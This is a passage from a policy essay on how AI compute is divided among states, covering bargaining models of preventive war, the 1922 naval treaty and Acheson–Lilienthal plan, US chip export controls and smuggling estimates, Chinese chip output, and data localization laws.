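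The threat of nuclear war works best against an invasion. A leading state could also come to dominate by outcompeting foreign companies and making other governments depend on its AI systems, and probably nobody would start a nuclear war over that. Weaker states would need leverage they could use more gradually, such as control over a supply that the leading state could not replace.

### Why can't a rising power promise restraint?

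Shares that protect everyone today may still cause a war if they are about to change. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should be a peaceful settlement that both prefer to fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that such a settlement exists even when they cannot divide the prize. They could draw lots for it, with the same odds that each would have in a war, and avoid the destruction. But the loser might refuse to accept the result.

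Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), described how the same difficulty can lead to a preventive war, which a declining state starts while it still has the advantage. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both sides know that the promise will be worthless once the balance has shifted. A party that cannot credibly promise not to use power it will gain later has a commitment problem. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even though it may not fear a future attack.

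A simple example has two periods, with a prize worth 1 in each. The rising side would win a war with probability *p* now and *p′* later. The winner keeps the prize from then on, and fighting reduces the declining side's payoff by *c*. The discount factor *d* is the value today of one unit in the second period.

If the declining side attacks now, it can expect

(1 − *p*)(1 + *d*) − *c*

If it waits, the rising side can offer it at most the whole prize in the first period, which is worth 1. In the second period the rising side makes the offer, and it gives the declining side only what that side could expect from fighting then, 1 − *p′* − *c*. Waiting is therefore worth at most

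1 + *d*(1 − *p′* − *c*)

The declining side attacks when the first amount is larger, which simplifies to

*d*(*p′* − *p*) > *p* + *c*(1 − *d*)

With *d* = 0.9, *p* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.2, attacking is worth 1.13 to the declining side. If the rising side's chance of winning, *p′*, will grow to 0.6, waiting is worth up to 1.18, so there is a peaceful deal. If it will grow to 0.8, waiting is worth at most 1.00, so the declining side attacks. The declining side switches from accepting a deal to attacking when *p′* is about 0.66.

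The result depends on who makes the later offer. In Powell's version of preventive war, the declining side makes it, and so keeps whatever both sides save by not fighting. If a war would cost the rising side *x*, the condition for an attack becomes

*d*(*p′* − *p*) > *p* + *c* + *dx*

If *x* is also 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.68, and even certain defeat in the second period would not make an attack worthwhile. A declining state is therefore safer if it will keep some bargaining power, for instance because the rising state still needs its chips or its market.

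A longer future makes peace harder, because a single concession now has to compensate the declining side for many worse years later. Fearon's model continues indefinitely, and with the same numbers, a rise to only 0.6 would lead to war, although the one-off loss of 0.2 is then very small compared with an endless series of prizes. In Powell's model, which also continues indefinitely, war destroys a fixed fraction *f* of everything that follows. If the two sides are patient, the declining one attacks when the odds shift by more than *f*/(1 − *f*). If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy half, no shift is large enough. So a balance is most fragile when war would destroy little and power shifts quickly.

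A balance can also fail when attacking first gives an advantage. In Fearon's account, no peaceful division holds if attacking first, rather than being attacked, raises a state's chance of winning by more than the share of the prize that both sides together would lose by fighting. Suppose a state would win 70% of the time if it attacked first and 30% of the time if it were attacked, a difference of 40 percentage points. If each side would lose 15% of the prize in a war, their combined loss would be 30%, so by this account no peaceful division would hold.

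In the classical European balance of power, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Fearon interprets this practice of compensation as a way to remove the rivals' reason for a preventive war. Powell also discusses prizes that are themselves a source of power, such as strategic land, where giving some up makes the next demand harder to resist. Fearon found that the two sides could still avoid war if each small concession only slightly changed their odds of winning one. Compute is this kind of prize, so moving it in small steps should be safer than handing over a large block, unless there is a threshold at which a few more chips make a big difference.

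Powell describes another risk. Even when neither state is gaining on the other, one may attack because deterring its rival every year would cost more in the long run than trying to eliminate it. President Eisenhower considered this possibility in a 1953 letter about the Soviet Union. In AI, staying level means buying a growing number of chips every year, and the cost could become a reason to stop trying to keep up.

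These models show that war can be rational, but not that it is likely. Fearon notes that German leaders in 1914 were more willing to risk war because they feared the growth of Russian power, but he doubts that this fear alone caused the war. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory explains how a shift in power can start a war, but not how fighting solves the problem and allows the war to end. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to AI and claims a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. That conclusion depends on whether rivals expect the shift in power to be large and sudden, and whether they can foresee it.

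### Battleships and atomic plants

Governments have tried to fix shares of a dangerous capability before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships and battlecruisers. The long-term limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or have guns larger than 16 inches. The parties scrapped many ships and, with a few exceptions, agreed not to start new ones for ten years.

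Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the treaty stopped the United States and Britain from fortifying many of their Pacific islands. That made Japan stronger near home than the size of its fleet suggested. American codebreakers had also read Japan's instructions to its negotiators, so the United States knew that Japan would accept 60% of the American tonnage, though it was asking for 70%.

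These shares were good by the coalition test because every signatory could turn some losing coalition into a winning one. For example, Britain and Japan together had just under half the total tonnage, so either France or Italy could have given them a majority.

The treaty lapsed anyway, because Japan's government decided it wanted more battleships than its share. The treaty limited aircraft carriers but not the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. It capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons, and navies soon competed to build as many as they could close to that size. A treaty signed in London in 1930 limited the smaller ships, but France and Italy did not accept those limits. Japan's navy and nationalist politicians resented the country's lower ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave. The limits ended in December 1936.

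The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946 proposed something closer to a partition of compute. A group of consultants led by David Lilienthal wrote it for a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official. They concluded that if countries ran their own atomic plants, inspectors alone could not stop them from building bombs. They wanted an international authority to control uranium supplies and to own and run every dangerous plant, including those that enriched uranium or made plutonium. Countries could carry out safer work, such as research with small reactors, under licence.

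The international authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among nations to maintain a strategic balance. If one country seized the plants on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs and would not be at a disadvantage. The balance was a backup in case the authority failed. While the authority functioned, no country would own any of the plants.

The consultants did not settle when the United States would stop making bombs or share what it knew, and that question helped to defeat the plan. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in June 1946, adding punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and existing bombs destroyed first, and it refused to give up its veto.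 Each side would have had to accept an immediate risk in return for a promise of later action. At the end of 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the main proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet agreement the plan was never carried out. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The Soviet Union might have rejected any plan that stopped its bomb project while the Americans kept their knowledge of how to build one. Nobody found out whether spreading nuclear plants among countries would have deterred anyone from seizing them.

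### What is different about AI?

The biggest difference between AI models and earlier weapons is that models can be copied. A country that seized a plutonium plant in 1950 would have gained one plant, and a navy that stole a battleship's design would still have needed years and thousands of tons of steel to build the ship. Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model, and the original owner may not notice. A country's share of AI capability could therefore change even if its share of chips were fixed.

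AI also changes much faster than battleships did. A battleship took several years to build and stayed useful for decades, so a ratio agreed in 1922 was still meaningful in 1930. A ratio of AI chips would go out of date much sooner, because the stock grows quickly and better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. In the two-period example, this could turn a gradual rise in *p′* into a sudden one.

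Secrecy can also upset a balance of power. Rivals could see a battleship under construction, although some navies still built cruisers well over the weight limit without admitting it. Rivals can see data centres too, but not the programs running inside them. This affects the risk of preventive war. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2014 that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investments. If rivals can see such an investment, the threat of a preventive attack can deter it. If they cannot, a state may try to build up in secret, and a nervous rival may attack without proof of a build-up.

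Lilienthal's group could also separate dangerous nuclear plants from safer ones, but the same AI chips can recommend videos, design drugs or train a military model. A rule that exempted civilian compute would therefore miss most of the compute that matters.

Compute is easier to share than battleships or atomic plants in that a country can rent some of its chips to a rival within days, in whatever quantity the two agree on. This could make it practical to compensate a rival in small steps, as long as the rival trusts the owner not to cut off its access.

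## Have export controls kept compute where it was meant to stay?

US export controls on AI chips are the largest attempt to decide how much compute each country may hold. The US government sets them for other countries through its power over chip designers and can change them at any time, whereas the battleship limits of 1922 were set by treaty. The controls have kept most of the world's best chips out of China. But about half of the compute available to Chinese companies comes from smuggled chips or rented foreign data centres.

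### Limits that kept moving

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first broad restrictions on exports of advanced chips, computers that contain them, and equipment for making them. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits. From November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country. BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls in December 2024 (Federal Register).

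In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, though the chip had complied with earlier rules. It lifted that restriction in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said China would not restart rare earth shipments until H20 sales resumed, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20, apparently to help Chinese chipmakers.

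In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire calls it the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. One condition is that a seller's shipments of such a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.

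That condition is a quota by ratio, like the 60% that Japan accepted in the naval treaty, but it covers only one product at a time. As American customers move to newer chips, they will buy fewer H200s, so the quota of half their purchases will shrink.

### The Diffusion framework

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule came closest to an official division of the world's compute. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* explains that it required a licence to export leading AI chips to any country and controlled the weights of closed models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, describes the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers that accepted security conditions.

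The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could buy almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost nothing. More than a hundred countries in between, such as India, Poland and Malaysia, could each buy up to a set limit.

American rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800. The ceiling for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could double that ceiling by signing a security agreement with Washington, and orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards it. A trusted local company could apply for a separate allowance that would rise to about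 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

American cloud companies could build beyond a country's ceiling if they kept at least half of their AI compute in the United States, at least three-quarters in the United States and the 18 allies combined, and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. A company with 1 million H100-equivalents could therefore have put up to 250,000 in the middle tier, with no more than 70,000 in a single country such as Malaysia.

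The framework allotted compute through numerical limits for countries and percentage limits for companies, but it set no ceiling for the United States. The basic ceiling for a middle-tier country was 0.25% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. That ceiling would have gone out of date quickly. The DayOne campus in Johor now has almost twelve times as much compute as Malaysia's basic ceiling would have allowed.

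Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, which gave buyers four months to stock up. Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. It is unclear from the article whether Malaysia was building its own cloud industry or passing the machines on to China.

The ceilings never took effect. After protests from industry and foreign partners, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). But it left the text in the regulations, and exporters were unsure which older requirements still applied. BIS did not confirm until 31 May 2026 that exporters still needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

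### Smuggled chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used two methods to estimate the number. Its median estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

According to public allegations from 2024 and 2025, chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s disappeared from legal supply chains. Two cases account for nine-tenths of that total. US prosecutors allege that people working for the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, though in their indictment they explicitly trace only $510 million of it to China. In the other case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia found only about 86,000 in its own inspections. Epoch AI cautions that courts have not confirmed most of the allegations and that some of the chips may never have reached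 China.

The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. If investigators had found 80% of smuggled chips, 300,000 known chips would imply a total of 375,000, but the total would be 3 million if they had found only 10%. Epoch AI's middle assumption is that about 25% are detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It then discounts for false allegations and failed deliveries, which brings its median estimate to 530,000 chips.

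The other calculation multiplies the number of vendors in China's grey market by how much each one sells, which gives 700,000. It builds on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). In one search of three Chinese online marketplaces, CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS described the data as patchy and probably unreliable.

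ChinaTalk's estimate of 450,000 smuggled H100-equivalents also started from a CNAS figure, so the closeness of these estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Customs records offer a separate check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the whole gap were AI servers priced as in the Supermicro case, smuggling through Malaysia would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate of the total.

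*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) goes further, putting the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. At the world average of about 1.5 kilowatts each, that would be around a million H100-equivalents, or more if many of the chips were newer and more efficient. The gigawatt figure comes from SemiAnalysis, which sells the underlying data and publishes only part of it, so outsiders cannot properly check it.

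Some of the public evidence that restricted AI chips are reaching China is weaker than it appears. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China, but China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them. The customs category also includes ordinary servers that exporters can sell freely. Prices are better evidence. Servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia were worth an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many of them contained AI chips.

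Authorities and investigators can document only a small part of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 diverted shipments, worth $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips in about six months. Under US pressure, Malaysia introduced permits for shipping American AI chips in 2025, and in October 2026 it seized $12.2 million worth of servers declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026, about 900 times the value of the seized servers.

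Stricter rules can make smuggling more profitable. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China during the few months in 2025 when the United States restricted the H20 chip.

### Rented chips

In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the finished models back to China, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) summarised. The plan did not require moving the chips out of Malaysia, where the export rules allowed them to be.

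According to Epoch AI, this kind of renting was generally legal unless the customer or the intended use fell under a separate restriction. ChinaTalk's figures show Chinese companies renting more than twice as much compute abroad as they have smuggled in, with rented and smuggled compute together making up just over half of the total available to them. ChinaTalk also argues that the US government cannot know what these companies do with rented compute unless cloud providers must identify their customers.

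### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule to restrict this renting, under the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule took effect three days later. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments.

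The rule controls the movement of chips rather than the rental contract. As Morrison Foerster explains, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. That threshold equals only about 760 H100s. Sites that share work over a network as a single system count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold simply by splitting a Chinese customer's computing among connected buildings. The requirement can also apply when a data centre changes its customers after the chips are delivered.

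Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an operator that wants to expand, but much less so for one content with the chips it has. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the rule's claims about whether past deployments were legal could be challenged.

A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor can install in Malaysia without one. Over time, this could shift ownership of the region's compute to American companies, even if the compute stays where it is.

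The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. American regulations presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless it qualifies for an exception, such as having an approved designer (Federal Register, 2026). The rule narrows those exceptions based on where the designer or its parent company is located. This matters because Huawei has relied on foreign factories. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

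BIS used the same rule to repeal most of the Diffusion framework, including its controls on model weights. American policy has therefore moved from setting how many chips each country can get towards deciding which companies may use them.

On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, whose members need a special licence to receive controlled American goods. Rhodium Group cites reports that the department had earlier paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted BIS, and had delayed the listing for months. A limit on compute depends on the agency that enforces it, and companies with billions of dollars at stake have good reason to lobby it.

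The new measures already seem to have had some effect. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have suspended loans. But a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

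### Could Chinese factories fill the gap?

A country that cannot buy enough chips can try to make them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total is just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of the estimate most favourable to Huawei. Huawei's best chip in 2026 has about half the processing speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

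Even that output depends on foreign parts. About 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use foreign high-bandwidth memory that was smuggled in or came from a stockpile of more than 10 million memory stacks that Chinese companies built up before the December 2024 controls. Only 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The other 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese suppliers can make in larger quantities, which limits the tasks these chips do well.

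Epoch AI expects Chinese companies to use up the stockpile in 2026. If Huawei then relied entirely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than in 2026, while Nvidia's output could approach 100 million. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia.

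China's position improves towards 2030 as its memory factories expand. Under very optimistic assumptions, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. By 2030, China's main problem would be making the processors. Nvidia's manufacturer can fit about twice as many transistors into the same area as Chinese chipmakers can, because China lacks the newest lithography machines and probably won't build its own before 2030.

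These forecasts cover only Huawei, but Alibaba, Baidu and others are also expanding production of their own chips. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output in 2028 would be about 1% of Nvidia's in H100-equivalents, or 3.2% by memory speed, which H100-equivalents leave out. Counting the other companies or measuring by memory speed would still leave Chinese output far below Nvidia's.

### What would stricter enforcement change?

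Rhodium Group projected the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms under two US policy scenarios. In the transactional scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American compute, but only through the large US cloud providers. In the enforcement scenario, Washington blocks smuggling, remote access and H200 sales.

| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production stays weak | Gap in 2030 if it grows strongly |
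|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement doubles the compute gap in 2027, from a starting ratio of 6 to 1, because it immediately affects the chips that Chinese firms smuggle, rent or buy under licence. By 2030, the gap under strict enforcement depends mostly on Chinese chip factories.

Critics of the controls argue that strict enforcement speeds up Chinese production. In the case most favourable to them, strict enforcement would guarantee strong growth and a transactional policy would guarantee weak growth. On these figures, the US lead in 2030 would be 5 to 1 under either policy. The argument for selling more must therefore depend on what happens after 2030, on benefits other than the size of the lead, or on Chinese production growing faster than in Rhodium Group's optimistic case.

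Rhodium Group thinks an inconsistent mix of the two policies is most likely, because the US government fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers keep changing. It also argues that neither policy makes sense unless the United States stops chip smuggling and unregulated chip rentals. A government cannot use access to its cloud as leverage if customers can get the same chips elsewhere.

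### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others who favour more sales argue that tighter controls push China to replace American technology. This could plausibly happen because Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's, and the faults they find help Huawei improve its software. Epoch AI describes the same process but thinks it has barely begun. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Huawei chips with help from Huawei's engineers, then gave up and returned to Nvidia.

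China's government wanted self-reliance before the controls existed. In 2017 it adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and a new state fund of around $138 billion invests in chips, AI and quantum computing, according to King's College London. When the United States allowed sales of the H20 and later the H200 chips, Beijing discouraged or blocked the purchases. Offering more chips may not keep China dependent on American suppliers, because its government can refuse them. Years of restrictions probably strengthened Beijing's wish to avoid those suppliers, but relaxing the rules does not seem to have reversed it.

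The evidence up to 2026 better supports the view that controls are maintaining the gap. Chinese companies still pay smugglers for Nvidia chips, which they would have little reason to do if Chinese chips were as good. The limits on memory and lithography machines also restrict the factories China needs to replace imports. Huang's argument would be stronger if the controls covered only finished chips.

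Whether export controls are worthwhile depends largely on how quickly AI progresses. Rhodium Group describes Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls as believing that the United States has a limited window, perhaps months, in which its compute lead could decide who first achieves full recursive self-improvement. If they are right, China's chip factories in 2032 hardly matter. If AI instead develops gradually over decades, a lead of a few years could be too small a benefit to justify creating a well-funded Chinese competitor.

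### A lead or a balance?

The controls aim to keep China behind, not to create a balance. A policy of balance would also limit the leader, or promise the weaker side a minimum share, and American rules do neither. Even in Rhodium Group's most favourable scenario for China, the United States would have three-quarters of the compute in the comparison. Someone seeking a balance would consider that gap too wide, but an American official is more likely to think the lead has shrunk too far.

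China also cannot rely on its current share of compute. In 2025, the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, allowed them again, and then announced sales of the much stronger H200. If a rival can withdraw a country's share at short notice, that country has less to lose by trying to overturn the arrangement. The Chinese government's refusal of H200s is therefore understandable, even though it leaves Chinese developers short of compute for now.

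Some supporters of strict export controls want the United States to keep its lead over China for the sake of safety. According to Rhodium Group's summary, they argue that full recursive self-improvement may be dangerous enough to justify limiting the speed of AI development, and that the United States can risk slowing down only if China slows down too. They think a wide lead gives the United States time to be careful. But the export rules do not require American companies to use that time, or limit how much compute they may build at home.

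## What does data localization show about borders in computing?

Governments tried to keep data inside their borders long before they tried to ration AI chips. Data localization laws require certain data to be stored or processed within a country. Economists have measured the effects of some of the older laws, and the results suggest that a country can gain data centres without gaining much control over them.

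### What the laws require

Some laws require only a local copy of the data. OECD/WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) gives the example of Sweden, where companies must keep accounting records in the country for seven years but may hold other copies abroad. Australia requires health records to stay in the country, though patients and registered healthcare providers can open them from overseas. The strictest laws ban transfers abroad or allow them only case by case.

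Only 14% of data localization measures directly target personal data, so privacy is a less common motive than one might expect. Many of the others cover banking, telecommunications or cloud services. Governments often want regulators or security agencies to have access to the data, or hope to build up their own technology industry.

China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure to store "important data" in the country. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) places China in the strictest of seven categories, for countries where a regulator must approve every transfer of personal data. But since March 2024, most companies have been able to send non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people a year abroad without approval.

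Russia has required companies to keep its citizens' personal data in Russian databases since 2015, and it blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for not complying. Russia is one category below China because companies can send data freely to countries that Russia considers safe enough.

India ranks near the bottom only because Kässi and Lehdonvirta look at general privacy laws. Since 2018, its central bank has required companies to store payments data in the country. According to the Hinrich Foundation's *How do data localization policies impact global digital trade?*, this raises costs for foreign providers and limits how far they can centralise their processing. In 2021 the central bank barred Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers, and the company took almost a year to satisfy the regulator.

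The European Union lets personal data leave if the destination protects it adequately or the company accepts approved contract terms. For other data, EU law forbids member states from making companies store it within national borders, but companies must give the authorities access wherever in the Union they keep it. This approach is sensible if a regulator mainly wants to read the files, since the server's location then doesn't matter.

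### What the laws changed

Strict data laws seem to bring in data centres, but mainly to countries whose industries sell directly to consumers. Kässi and Lehdonvirta tracked data centre openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. By the end of that period, 71 of the countries had adopted a law at least as strict as the EU's. They compared each country before and after its law with countries that had no such law yet. On average, a new law brought 0.7 extra data centres a year, a rise of 21%, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true effect could be zero. In countries with more consumer-facing industries, the gain was 1.3 a year, or 33%.

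That second result is somewhat fragile, because it loses statistical significance after correcting for the number of groups tested, unless the most extreme values are capped first. But cryptocurrency mining centres, which handle no personal data, showed no similar rise, so a general building boom is an unlikely explanation.

Kässi and Lehdonvirta's model treats a data law as a quota, under which a company must do at least a share *ω* of its computing at home. If home computing costs *h* per unit and foreign computing costs a lower price *r*, the average price is

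*r* + *ω*(*h* − *r*)

A stricter law raises *ω*, which makes computing more expensive, so companies use less of it. Whether home computing grows depends on the gap between home and foreign prices. Suppose foreign computing costs 1, the quota for home computing rises from 20% to 50%, and demand is inversely proportional to the square of the price. If home computing costs 1.2, total computing falls by 11% and home computing more than doubles. If home computing costs 5, the total falls by 64% and home computing falls by a tenth. A country with expensive electricity could therefore end up with less computing at home than before. The study's finding that home computing rose more in countries with cheaper electricity fits this.

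Companies expect strict localization to be expensive. In a 2022 survey with 85 full responses, firms estimated that a local storage rule would raise their data management costs by 16%, or by 55% if it also banned transfers. The second figure is less solid because the OECD assumed a 500% cost increase for firms that said they would stop their activities. About 8% of respondents said they would be unable to operate in some markets, so this assumption may account for around 40 of the 55 percentage points. Three-quarters of the responses also came from larger firms.

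OECD/WTO then put the survey results into a model of world trade. If every country required local copies, world GDP would fall by less than 0.1%. If every country also banned transfers in finance, telecommunications and IT services, it would fall by 0.5%, and if no data could leave any country, it would fall by 4.5%. These are simulations of extreme policies, so the comparison between them is more useful than any single number. In the model, requiring a local copy costs far less than stopping data from leaving.

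There is little evidence that localization makes data safer. About 70% of the surveyed firms doubted that local storage improved security, privacy or innovation, or were unsure, although businesses have their own reasons to dislike such rules. The OECD adds that where data is stored does not necessarily affect whether anyone safeguards it.

None of these studies measures who controls the machines. Kässi and Lehdonvirta count sites and capacity, not owners, and American companies run many of the largest data centres outside the United States. Localization can shift control when the operator changes along with the location. In 2018 Apple handed the storage of its Chinese customers' iCloud data to a state-owned company in Guizhou and began keeping the encryption keys in China, where the authorities could demand them under Chinese law.

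### Microsoft and the French Senate

In 2013, US investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails it stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that US warrants don't apply to data held abroad, and won on appeal in 2016. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which made clear that such warrants do cover data stored abroad.

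In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned two Microsoft France managers under oath. heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that the questions concerned data Microsoft receives through UGAP, a central purchasing body for schools and town halls. The inquiry asked whether Microsoft could guarantee that it would never pass French citizens' data to foreign authorities without French approval. The company's legal director, Anton Carniaux, answered "Non, je ne peux pas le garantir" (no, I cannot guarantee it), according to the Senate's summary of the inquiry, *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*.

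Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU* notes that Microsoft promises to challenge American demands for European data. Microsoft also told the senators that no European company or public body had been affected so far, according to ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act*. The testimony is good evidence of what US law could force Microsoft to do, but it does not show that the US government has taken any French public data this way.

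The senators were most critical of a national platform for health data, which France created in 2019 and hosted with Microsoft. The health ministry said that only Microsoft met all its requirements. Documents the inquiry obtained suggested that a French alternative was secure enough, but would have cost more and taken five to eight months longer to set up. Microsoft was originally meant to host the data for two years, but still hosted it six years later. A witness told a parliamentary hearing in April 2026 that the platform had chosen the French provider Scaleway, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 32* (2026).

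### What a sovereign cloud changes

American cloud companies have responded to these worries with "sovereign" versions of their services. In Microsoft's version, the data stays in Europe, European staff control access and customers control the encryption, according to BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle*. Encryption helps the most, because if only the customer has the key, Microsoft can hand over only unreadable files. But a server normally has to decrypt data before working on it, so a hospital running an AI model on patient records must either trust whoever operates the machine or use chips that seal off the data while they process it.

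Another approach is to let a European company run American software. Orange and Capgemini set up Bleu, a French company that offers Microsoft's services and is meant to be out of reach of US law. The Senate inquiry rejected this as a solution because France would still depend on American technology, and the American supplier could interrupt access to it. Bleu reduces the risk that the US government reads French data much more than the risk that it cuts off France's access to the technology.

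A fully European provider would reduce both risks, though it would probably still buy American chips. The French government has also struggled to follow its own policy. Since 2021 it has told ministries to use specially certified cloud services for sensitive data, yet the education ministry recently signed a large contract for Microsoft products.

### A chip can only be in one place

An important limit of comparing data with compute is that anyone can copy data at almost no cost, and many people can use it at once. If Microsoft gives a US court a file from a French server, the file also stays in France, and the customer may never find out. Requiring companies to keep a copy at home therefore does little to keep data from anyone else. A chip can be in only one place, so the French police can reach a chip in France and the FBI cannot.

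Location therefore matters more for compute than for data or model weights. A host country has power over the hardware on its territory, but a foreign developer can keep the weights elsewhere and decide who uses them.

### Who keeps what if relations break?

Suppose an American company runs a large AI data centre in a country that falls out with the United States. Each side could hurt the other, but one could do so faster.

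| | What the host state can do | What the foreign owner or supplier can do | When it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Enter the site, unplug it or take it over | Very little on the spot | Hours |
| Chips | Keep them running | Refuse spare parts and new chips | Months to years |
| Management software | Keep the installed copy, if it works without the owner's keys | Revoke keys and stop updates | Hours to months |
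| Closed models | Very little, unless it obtains the weights | End the service and delete local copies | Hours to days |
| Open models | Keep and run any copy it has | Withhold the next version | Months |
| Data on the site | Keep whatever it can read | Keep any copies elsewhere | Immediately |

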